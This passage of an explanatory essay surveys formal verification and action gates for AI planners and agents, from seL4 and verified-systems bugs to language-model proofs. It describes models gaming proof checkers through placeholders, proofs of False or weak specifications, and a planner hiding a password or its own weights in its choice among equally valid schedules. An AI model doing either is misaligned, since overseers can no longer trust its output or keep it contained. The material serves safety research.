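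2. A simple procedure goes through the program and produces a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The author finds a proof of the formula and attaches it.
4. The receiver works out the formula again from the program that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes it.

The program can then run at full speed with no further checks. If someone alters it in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it, and any altered version that still passes the check also obeys the policy.

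One of Necula's examples is a short machine-language routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its author has to supply the loop invariant that one register always holds a valid list and another always holds an integer. The proof shows that the invariant is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it, so the routine ends with an integer.

Finding the right invariant for a larger program can take great ingenuity, and no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If ten rules could apply at each of 40 steps, a blind search would have 10⁴⁰ possible sequences to search, but the checker would examine only 40 steps.

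The policy in this example requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that returned zero for every list would also pass. Necula wanted to protect the receiver's memory, and for that purpose wrong sums don't matter.

This design suits software better than reactors or hospitals because the checker examines the same instructions the processor will run, and many useful policies concern only what happens inside the machine.

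### seL4 and the helicopter

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known piece of verified software. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions, which can communicate only through channels the designers allow.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the kernel's size as about 10,000 lines of code and its proof's as about 480,000. Writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took nine. The kernel was nearly as fast as a similar unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, compared with 206.

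According to the seL4 project, the original 2009 proof showed only that the code matched its specification. Later proofs showed that the compiled program matches the code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and that the specification implies several security properties. One of these is integrity, which means a program can never change data without permission. The integrity theorem assumes nothing about the program, just as the proof for a strict shield assumes nothing about the learner.

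DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the kernel under attack in its HACMS programme, using vehicles that included a small quadcopter and the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. At the outset, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

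The researchers then rebuilt the software, rewriting about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). They proved, among other things, that the new software ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and couldn't break in.

In the next phase, the researchers gave the red team full administrator's rights inside a partition that ran Linux and the camera software, both unverified. The attackers wrecked the camera software but couldn't leave the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew safely.

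This is close to what a gate needs to do with an opaque planner. The kernel confined code that an enemy fully controlled, and nobody had to inspect that code. But the camera partition could still send false data through its permitted channel to the component that managed the mission, so that component had to check the data itself. Isolation can restrict a planner to making proposals, but something else has to determine whether a proposal is safe.

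DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system since, and that hackers also failed at a public challenge at the DEF CON conference. But it overstates the result when it claims that a proof of this kind "implies someone cannot hack it". As Fisher and colleagues explain, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks requiring physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. The attacks are valuable evidence partly because they tested this informal step, although one team's failure over six weeks is much weaker evidence than a proof.

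### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for bugs that their proofs had missed. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages are lost. The researchers spent more than eight months examining the three systems and found 16 bugs.

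| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | The server expected a whole request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |

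These are examples from working software of the gate's model gaps, specification gaps and unsound verifiers. The 11 bugs in the top row arose where the verified code met the network, the disk or the computer's limited memory. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. One server erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash between the two steps would lose both. Another let a client inject extra commands by putting a line break inside a request.

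The specification bug in IronFleet did no harm at the time, because the program handled repeated requests correctly. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this handling by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the network duplicated a client's request to add 1 to a counter, the altered server would add 2. The developers agreed that the specification allowed this but didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had set out to prove. In Chapar, a check in a client program tested a condition that the program had just established, so the check could never fail.

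The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build system approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover shipped with incompatible libraries that made it crash, and the build system did not detect the crash message. Interrupting a related tool also made it report that the files had passed. Neither bug was in the proof-checking logic. Both would have been harmless if the tools had treated a missing result as a failed check.

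Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the three verified systems use to keep their computers consistent. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement and were the main thing the developers had verified. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, and the verified ones were research prototypes.

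Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, gave a similar result. Researchers tested 11 compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which has a correctness proof, but these were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

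Fonseca and colleagues attribute the success to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if its code contains an error and the specification or the verifier contains a matching error that hides it. Programmers making honest mistakes rarely produce such a pair. The argument is weaker for an author that searches for programs the verifier will accept. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of the tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

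### What the hardware does outside the model

Every proof about software relies on some description of the machine. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's proofs assume, without verifying, that about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as described, and that any device able to write directly to memory is either absent or well behaved. The page recommends worrying about these assumptions more than about the proof checking, because they are "much more likely to cause problems".

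The model behind seL4's proof of confidentiality does not include time. Processors cache recently used data, so the speed of one program's memory accesses can depend on what another program has just done. By timing its own work, a program may learn something about another without receiving any message from it. The proof covers information that passes through the kernel's own storage, but not these timing leaks. Engineers have to measure and reduce the leaks by other means. Proving that there are none would require new guarantees about the hardware.

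The vault's written model had a similar gap. In software, at least, the people who wrote the model can list what it leaves out. A missing effect also doesn't undermine every theorem about the kernel. The integrity proof concerns changes to data, so timing leaks don't invalidate it.

### Programs and proofs by language models

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code, and proofs like it are too much work for most software. Language models could greatly reduce that work. The programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

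Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. A model usually had five attempts at each task and received the error messages after each failure. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, and on 44% in Verus, which works similarly for Rust. The success rate was 27% in Lean, where the model has to construct much more of the proof itself.

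On a simpler Dafny task, where the model is given a finished program and adds the hints the prover needs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) attributes the 68% to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. All of these rates probably understate what current models can do.

The models had less success when they also had to write the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of 189 Lean tasks, a correct specification for 52.3% and a complete proof for 4.9%. A wrong specification is more dangerous than a failed proof. The checker rejects a failed proof, but it accepts a valid proof that a program meets the wrong requirement.

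One of the vericoding tasks shows how easily this can happen. The program has to add two binary numbers, and its specification has two conditions:

- the output contains only zeros and ones;
- the value of the output equals the sum of the two inputs.

If a translation into another language lost the second condition, a program that always answered 0 would pass, with a proof.

Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between the three languages and asked a model to compare each translation with the original. This caught attempts to make verification trivial, for example by replacing a difficult condition with "true". They then inspected a random sample by hand and still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had been translated incompletely, and others were incomplete from the start because the people who wrote them left out part of what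 they meant.

Specifications are harder to get right for existing software than for small exercises. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asks models to fix real software issues and prove that the fixes work. A proof counts only if its axioms are right and the verified version of the program behaves like the code that runs. The researchers tested both conditions with random inputs and deliberate attempts to break them. They used a panel of language models to audit the specifications, and they describe its verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

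### Can a model game a proof checker?

Language models learn to program partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them when their code passes a set of tests. Some learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple claimed that a trusted proof checker's feedback is much harder to hack, because the model has to prove that its program is correct in all cases.

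Suppose a model has to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that just stores those four answers would pass the tests. But no choice of stored answers would pass a proof checker whose specification states the full rule for every year, so Dalrymple is right about this kind of cheating.

But the reward may depend on more than the checker. Lean has a small kernel that checks every step of a finished proof, but a training program usually reads the result from other software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a finished proof. Another command requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have produced proofs of False, Lean's name for a statement that can't be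 true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such proof is enough to "prove" that any program meets any specification. The paper warns that models will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which based its reward on results from a server that compiles Lean proofs, argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

Lean's kernel has had bugs too. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean's developers fixed one that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model, and later three more that were found when AI systems attacked the kernel as a test. An OpenAI agent used one of the three to produce two different proofs of False. This shows that AI systems can find errors in the part of the design that Dalrymple proposed to trust, though it is not a case of a model secretly cheating, since OpenAI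 reported the three bugs.

Evidence that models cheat without being asked is mixed. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen every answer for ways around the verifier, including some they had seen models use during the experiments. The simplest is to write "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. But *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gave two models 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove. A model could have cheated by mistranslating a problem into an easier one to prove, but the researchers found no systematic sign of this, and the models' definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. They caution that current methods can't detect some kinds of mistranslation. The experiment also tested models that had already been trained, and a model rewarded for passing the checker throughout a long training run would have many more chances to discover that mistranslation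 helps it pass.

Dalrymple's comparison with tests holds if somebody else writes a strong specification and the training program accepts only what the kernel has checked. Tests check very few of the possible inputs, whereas a proof checker has a limited number of faults that engineers can find and fix. Lean's community has released a stricter checker that permits only a conservative set of axioms and forbids risky commands. A second, independently written checker would also help, because a false proof would then have to exploit a fault in each.

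Even then, we have to trust the logic itself. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a safety proof depends on the logic never leading to a contradiction. That is also a claim about what never happens, and the safety proof doesn't establish it. The specification is still the more practical problem. If the model writes that too, the easiest way for it to cheat is to write a weak one, which works even when the checker has no bugs.

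Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for weak specifications with a tool that disables pieces of code at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably doesn't cover what the missing code did. On three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap about repeated requests. The method takes little enough computation to use on programs written by AI, but it can reveal a missing requirement only if the program already meets it. If neither the program nor the specification deals with repeated requests, the tool has no relevant code to disable.

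## Action gates for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so that its output can send an email, edit a file or move a robot arm. Researchers have built many gates for such agents. These gates do much the same job as the shields around reinforcement-learning agents, but they check proposals from a model trained mostly on text, and a proposal may be a whole plan or a program.

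### Propose, check, try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) described an early version of an action gate in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model proposes a plan, and external checkers, called critics, each test a different aspect of it. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives the error and tries again until a plan passes.

Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot hand stacks blocks, shows how this works. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The model's first plan is to pick up B and put it on A. In the critic's world model, the hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the critic reports that B isn't clear. The model's next plan moves A to the table first, and the critic accepts it.

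If the critics are sound, every plan that passes is correct in the world model, however bad the language model is at planning. The language model's ability determines only whether the loop ever finds a plan.

In 2024, language models had limited ability to produce correct plans. On a set of standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans could be carried out and reached the goal. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce a correct plan 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because error messages help the model solve some problems, while it keeps failing at others. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld problems without being shown an example, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that would not have affected a conventional planning program.

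Kambhampati and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did worse on a colouring task when it criticised its own answers. The task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them, and it sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and moved on to a wrong one.

Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The argument for external critics has held up better, but the critics need a correct world model. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can draft one if people check and correct it.

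### A valid plan and the right plan

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for language models that plan household chores in a simulator. Its world model tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Each action has preconditions. For example, the robot can pick something up only if it has found an object and its hand is empty, and it can put something in a container only if the container is open.

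The gate checks the plan one step at a time and updates the five facts after each step. It stops at the first step whose preconditions fail and reports the reason. The language model then rewrites the rest of that part of the plan and leaves the other parts unchanged. The gate is about 250 lines of ordinary code and typically takes 0.008 milliseconds to check a plan.

Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that violated a precondition. For a planner that wrote its whole plan in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The simulator judged the steps independently of the gate. Planners that already worked in a more structured way gained less, and those gains could have been due to chance.

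Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe, but the rules mostly describe what the robot is able to do. A plan to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on could satisfy all of them.

A second test used 305 household tasks from another benchmark, which scored the plans with its own model of the world. The gate removed redundant steps from every language model's plans. It raised the share of executable plans by 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points for the two smaller models and lowered it slightly for a larger one. It didn't change how many plans were correct.

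A valid plan may not be the right one. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions leave behind. It is right if it also achieves what the person wanted. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the potato in the fridge. The robot finds an apple, picks it up, goes to the fridge, opens it and puts the apple inside. Every precondition holds, so the gate approves the plan even though it leaves the potato on the counter.

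A gate could also check the goal, by requiring the potato to be in the fridge at the end. Somebody then has to turn each request into an exact condition, which can go wrong in the same way as a weak program specification. Bui and colleagues had this problem even in a simulator, where one automatic goal checker gave reference plans a score of only 8%. They asked two people to judge 72 results instead, without telling them which planner had produced each one. The full system completed 53% of the tasks, compared with 40% for the planner that wrote its plan in one go. But the full system also looked up examples of earlier plans, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone.

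Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that a plan can satisfy every safety rule and still serve a mission the user never authorised.

### Safety for any source of proposals

Where engineers can state the constraints exactly, a gate can do more than catch mistakes. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, use one to speed up a trusted planner. An optimisation program, or solver, can run a battery or schedule power stations without breaking any constraints, but it is slow if it has to solve a new problem at every step. A language model can draft several steps at once, though nobody can rely on them. The system combines the two:

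1. The untrusted source proposes the next few actions, typically four.
2. A verifier simulates them in order and cuts the list just before the first action that would break a constraint.
3. A cost check keeps as many of the remaining actions as it can without letting the estimated total cost rise too far.
4. The system carries out the actions that are left. If there are none, the solver supplies one action, which the verifier also checks.

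The cost check uses an estimate *V* of what the solver would spend from a given state to the end of the day. It accepts a series of steps if

cost of the steps + *V*(after) ≤ (1 + τ) × *V*(before),

where τ is the extra cost that the operator will tolerate. Suppose the solver would spend an estimated €10 from now on, and τ is 4%, so the limit is €10.40. Three drafted steps cost €2 and leave an estimated €8.30 to spend, which makes €10.30, so they pass. If adding the fourth step raises the total to €10.70, the gate drops that step.

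The safety proof is very short. The system carries out only actions that the verifier has approved, whether they came from the draft or from the solver, so it never breaks a constraint. The source of the draft doesn't appear in the argument. Zhou and colleagues state three assumptions:

- In every state that the system can reach, the solver returns an action that the verifier accepts.
- The cost estimate is within a known distance of the true cost at the start and end of each accepted series of steps.
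- The source of proposals may be anything at all, including an adversary.

Safety needs only the first of these, along with an exact verifier. The limit on the cost estimate's error matters for the bill.

The assumption about the solver is stronger than it looks, because an action can satisfy every constraint now and still leave no safe action later. Strict shields and the simplex architecture check for this, but here the engineers have to rule it out themselves before they can use the theorem.

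The verifier has to be exact because even a small error can let a violation through. Suppose a battery holds at most 10 kWh and currently contains 9.5 kWh. A proposal to add 0.6 kWh would bring it to 10.1 kWh, but a neural network whose estimates may be off by 0.2 kWh could predict 9.95 kWh and approve it. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a neural network to estimate costs but never to decide whether an action is allowed.

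They tested six language models on simulated battery management, with 50 runs each. None of the models had any special training for the task.

| Language model | Runs with violations, no gate | Runs with violations, gate | Extra cost with gate | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
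| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 0% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | 0% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

Without the gate, the four models that obeyed the constraints still cost 35% to 42% more than the solver. The researchers also wrote an adversary that used full knowledge of the gate to try to cause violations. The gate rejected everything the adversary proposed, so the solver did all the work and the system saved no time.

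On a larger problem, scheduling power stations over 48 steps, drafts from Qwen3-8B made runs 2.96 times as fast on average, at an extra cost of 2.1%. A better planner therefore makes the system faster without changing the safety argument. The experiments were simulations, though, and do not show how the gate would perform with a battery that had lost some capacity.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

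A battery's limits are easy to check at each step. An assistant that sends emails and makes payments may have to follow rules of very different kinds, and its actions are often impossible to undo. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce on such an agent while meeting two requirements:

- The gate is *sound* if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
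- The gate is *transparent* if it changes nothing when everything the agent proposes obeys the rule.

Either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that approves everything is transparent.

An action gate can enforce a payment limit without inspecting the agent's planner. Suppose the agent may send any one person at most £100 a day, and on one day it proposes payments of £60, £30 and £20 to the same person. The gate keeps a running total, approves the first two payments and blocks the third, which would bring the total to £110. This check uses only the payments already made and the one being proposed.

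Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. No gate can be both sound and transparent for this rule. If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and nobody can take the payment back. But blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was going to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Engineers could also change the rule so that the confirmation has to come first.

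Ray proves that, for any rule that can be satisfied, a sound and transparent gate exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, the rule must be a safety property, the kind that strict shields enforce, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment. Second, the actions so far and the facts available to the gate must be enough to determine whether the next action would violate the rule.

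If both conditions hold, the gate blocks the actions that would complete a violation. If the rule isn't a safety property, some endless series of actions breaks it even though the agent could still comply at every point. A transparent gate has to allow each of those actions, so it can't prevent the violation.

The theorem assumes that the gate has the correct facts. To enforce a rule against emailing personal information to strangers, however, the gate may have to rely on another language model to judge whether a message contains personal information. The judge gives each proposed action a score, and the designers choose the score at which the gate blocks. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more acceptable actions. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to find the best possible trade-off for a given amount of information. Improving on that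 trade-off requires more information, because no other rule can do better with the same scores.

Ray's tests showed a poor trade-off between missing violations and blocking acceptable instructions. He had 23 judges score 132 short instructions, then used a standard procedure to set thresholds that would limit missed violations. With a 5% limit, the procedure made every judge block everything. With a 10% limit, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. The results were poor partly because only 35 of the instructions were violations. Each calibration used about half of them, which is too few to support a 5% limit even for a perfect judge.

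Ray also ran gates alongside a working agent, for 949 runs each. The stricter gate prevented most harmful outcomes but blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of tool calls and hardly affected task completion, but its effect on harmful outcomes could have been due to chance.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents might behave identically without a gate, but after a refusal one might give up while the other tries a different violation. Ray proves that recordings made without a gate can't always show how well the gate will work, even if the judge's scores are known exactly. A sound gate doesn't have this problem, because it stops the second violation too. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, each new attempt is another chance to get through, so the planner's reaction to a refusal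 affects the system's safety.

The rules can also be hard to check. Engineers might want a program that warns them if a set of rules never forbids anything. Ray shows that no program can do this reliably once the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be compared with zero. He also describes a more limited rule language that makes such checks possible and still covers daily payment limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

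### A program that might open a safe

Agents also write programs, and a gatekeeper may have to approve a whole program before it runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on what such a gatekeeper can do. In the main example, a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook to certify programs, and each approval needs a certificate that a simple checker can test in a finite time. The programs may run for any length of time.

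Even a program that is a few lines long and easy to understand can be hard to certify as safe. For example, a program could try 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe only if it reaches a number that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number above 2 is such a sum, so certifying that the program will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved that none exists, so nobody can currently certify the program.

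Somebody might prove Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow, so one hard puzzle isn't enough for a theorem. The general argument uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program *Q*, and write a second program that runs *Q* internally and opens the safe if *Q* stops. The second program is safe exactly when *Q* runs forever.
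2. Suppose that some rulebook certifies every safe program and no unsafe one.
3. Run *Q* one step at a time. Between steps, test possible certificates for the second program, one after another.
4. If *Q* stops, we will see it stop. If *Q* runs forever, the second program is safe, so a certificate exists and we will eventually find it.
5. Either way, we learn whether *Q* stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the rulebook can't exist.

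For this rule, the limit applies only to confirming that programs comply. Anyone who runs a program that will open the safe will eventually see it happen, but no amount of watching can show that every compliant program will stay compliant. Pérez-Acle also considers two other rules, that a published report must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually receive an answer. For these, no rulebook can confirm all the violations either.

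Making the rulebook longer doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, which would make it unsafe. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search goes on forever and the program is in fact safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. Engineers could add it to the rulebook as a special case, but the new rulebook would fail to certify a new program of the same kind.

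A time limit makes every case decidable. If the system stops each program after a million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for that long and see whether it tries to open the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker can avoid being wrong only by taking so long that the program runs out of time.

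### Refusing some safe programs

The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. It doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that also refuses some safe programs. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the programs that the gatekeeper has to approve to be useful. It needs a set *A* that it can check, such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

For example, the gatekeeper could approve only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe. A program can check this quickly, and no unsafe program passes. The gatekeeper refuses the Goldbach program, which may well be safe, but few people need it. Necula's proof-carrying code follows the same principle by refusing any program that arrives without a proof. So does the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's core.

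The number of useful programs a gate loses this way depends on the quality of its checks. Pérez-Acle applied the simple rule about forbidden instructions to every possible model of a very small machine. The rule approved 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods determined without error whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions in a simple language. Only 1.6% of a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of those.

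Random programs are a poor guide to what a searching planner would write. A planner could easily delay the harmful step until after the test, so a gate that relied on short tests would be unsafe against it. A gate that requires a certificate would reject the program. The theorem therefore limits a sound gate's usefulness without making it less safe.

Another option is to let the program run and check each action as it comes. "Never open the safe" is a safety property, so by Ray's theorem a gate can enforce it without blocking anything else. A gate that controls the lock could let the Goldbach program search indefinitely and block only the command to open the safe, without having to settle the conjecture. But stopping a program halfway can do harm, for instance if it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another. The gate also has to recognise the harmful action, which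 is much easier when the action is opening a safe than when it is sending an email.

### Actions outside the gate's model

These guarantees cover only actions that pass through the gate. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) limit their claims accordingly in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They propose a gate that makes it impossible for a language model to carry out a forbidden action with any tool the gate controls. They add that a permitted action can still do harm, since someone allowed to send emails can send a harmful one.

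Engineers also need to know what the tools connect to. In 2026, agents reached real organisations' systems from tests that developers had wrongly assumed were isolated, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure. If a gate's world model includes the same wrong assumption, even a sound verifier could approve a command that does damage outside the test.

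Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on language-model agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for the agents that most need a gate, those that change configurations or act without waiting for a person.

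## What inspecting the planner still adds

A gate determines whether a plan is acceptable. Usually many plans are, and the planner picks the one that the system carries out. Even a perfect gate doesn't show why the planner picked that plan over another.

### Messages in the choice of plan

Suppose a planner writes a warehouse's daily delivery schedule. Ten pairs of deliveries can go in either order without affecting cost or safety, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schedules are equally good and the gate approves them all. Anyone who knows the code can read the order of each pair as a 0 or a 1. The choice of schedule therefore carries up to

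log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

of information, and 100 daily schedules carry up to 1,000 bits. At the usual eight bits per character, that is a text of 125 characters. A 12-character password for the warehouse's network would take ten days.

Every schedule here is safe to carry out, unlike the plans a planner finds by searching for errors in a world model. The harm comes later, when the recipient uses the password. The specification can't forbid schedules that contain messages, because every schedule spells out some message in some code. Inspectors, however, could look inside the planner for a link between the password and the order of the deliveries.

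The planner could also misuse its choices without sending any messages. If it gave every urgent delivery to the same haulier, the warehouse might come to depend on that company, even though each schedule was acceptable on its own.

### Answers that leave no choice

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) addresses the worry that a planner could hide messages in its output. Ammann would require proof that the proposed solution is correct and that no other solution is. The planner could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, so its response would carry at most one bit.

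In the warehouse, engineers could ask for the cheapest safe schedule and add a rule for ties, such as putting the lower order number first, so that only one of the 1,024 schedules qualifies. Over 100 days, the planner could still send 100 bits by refusing on some days and answering on others. If the operators replaced it after its first refusal, it could only refuse on one of the 100 days or not at all, which leaves 101 possibilities, or about 6.7 bits.

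The limit holds only if nothing else about the answer varies. A commenter under Ammann's post points out that an AI system could answer some questions faster than others, or use more energy on them. A planner that could submit its schedule at any of 1,024 moments could again send all ten bits through its timing, unless the operators released every schedule at the same time of day. The planner could also send information through its choice of proof, because a true statement usually has many proofs, so the checker has to delete the proofs before anyone else can read them.

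Some tasks have only one correct answer, such as listing a number's prime factors in ascending order or determining whether a finished design meets a standard, but most design tasks have many. Many different bridges could carry the same traffic, and endless different programs can sort a list correctly. Engineers can make the answer unique by asking for the best one, but then somebody has to prove that nothing better exists, which is often much harder than proving that one plan is safe. For the shortest program that does a given job, this proof can be impossible, because no method can always establish that every shorter program fails. And if the warehouse would accept any schedule within 1% of the lowest cost, the planner can again choose among different schedules.

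Ammann's weaker alternative is to limit the entropy of the choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. If the planner picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

For 1,024 equally likely schedules, this comes to 10 bits. If the planner could choose from only four schedules, each could carry at most 2 bits, and 100 days of schedules at most 200 bits. In this example, engineers could do better by tossing a coin for each pair after the planner has submitted its schedule. That destroys the message without making the schedule worse, but it works only for differences the engineers know to be unimportant.

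Dalrymple proposed a similar limit in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He would restrict and penalise the complexity of plans so that an AI system could not use them to smuggle itself out of its container. At ten bits a day, copying out a network with a billion 16-bit weights (16 billion bits) would take more than four million years. The password took ten days, so a limit that easily prevents a whole network from escaping may not stop a short message.

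### People in the world model

People read the planner's schedules, act on them and form beliefs about the system that wrote them. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter, probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this was a good example of what the approach would not handle. The commenter mentions doing part of a PhD in program synthesis, and CHAI, the research centre Shah later joined, describes the same start to his doctorate in its profile *Rohin Shah*.

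The commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops AI systems from exploiting that psychology. If the answer was to use such systems only where engineers can prove a solution correct and unique, he wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that would cover.

Nondeterminism worked well for the village's water demand, but it is hard to use for people's reactions to a message. If the world model includes every possible reaction, some will be harmful, and the gate will have to refuse every message. If engineers include only ordinary reactions, an unusually persuasive message may cause one that the model leaves out. To choose a useful range between these, engineers would need to know how strongly a message can influence people.

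Another commenter suggested filling the gap by including in the model an assumption that fewer than *N* bits of information can't manipulate anyone. Each answer would carry at most one bit, and people would use the system no more than *N* times. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and that 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits over a year. Drugs and other physical influences on the mind would need separate checks. The reply didn't include an estimate of how much useful work the system could still do under these limits.

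A more basic weakness of counting bits is that it measures how many messages the planner can choose from, not how much damage the worst one could do. A single false "yes" could persuade engineers to restart a damaged reactor. Requiring a proof would rule out the false answer, but getting no answer can mislead people too.

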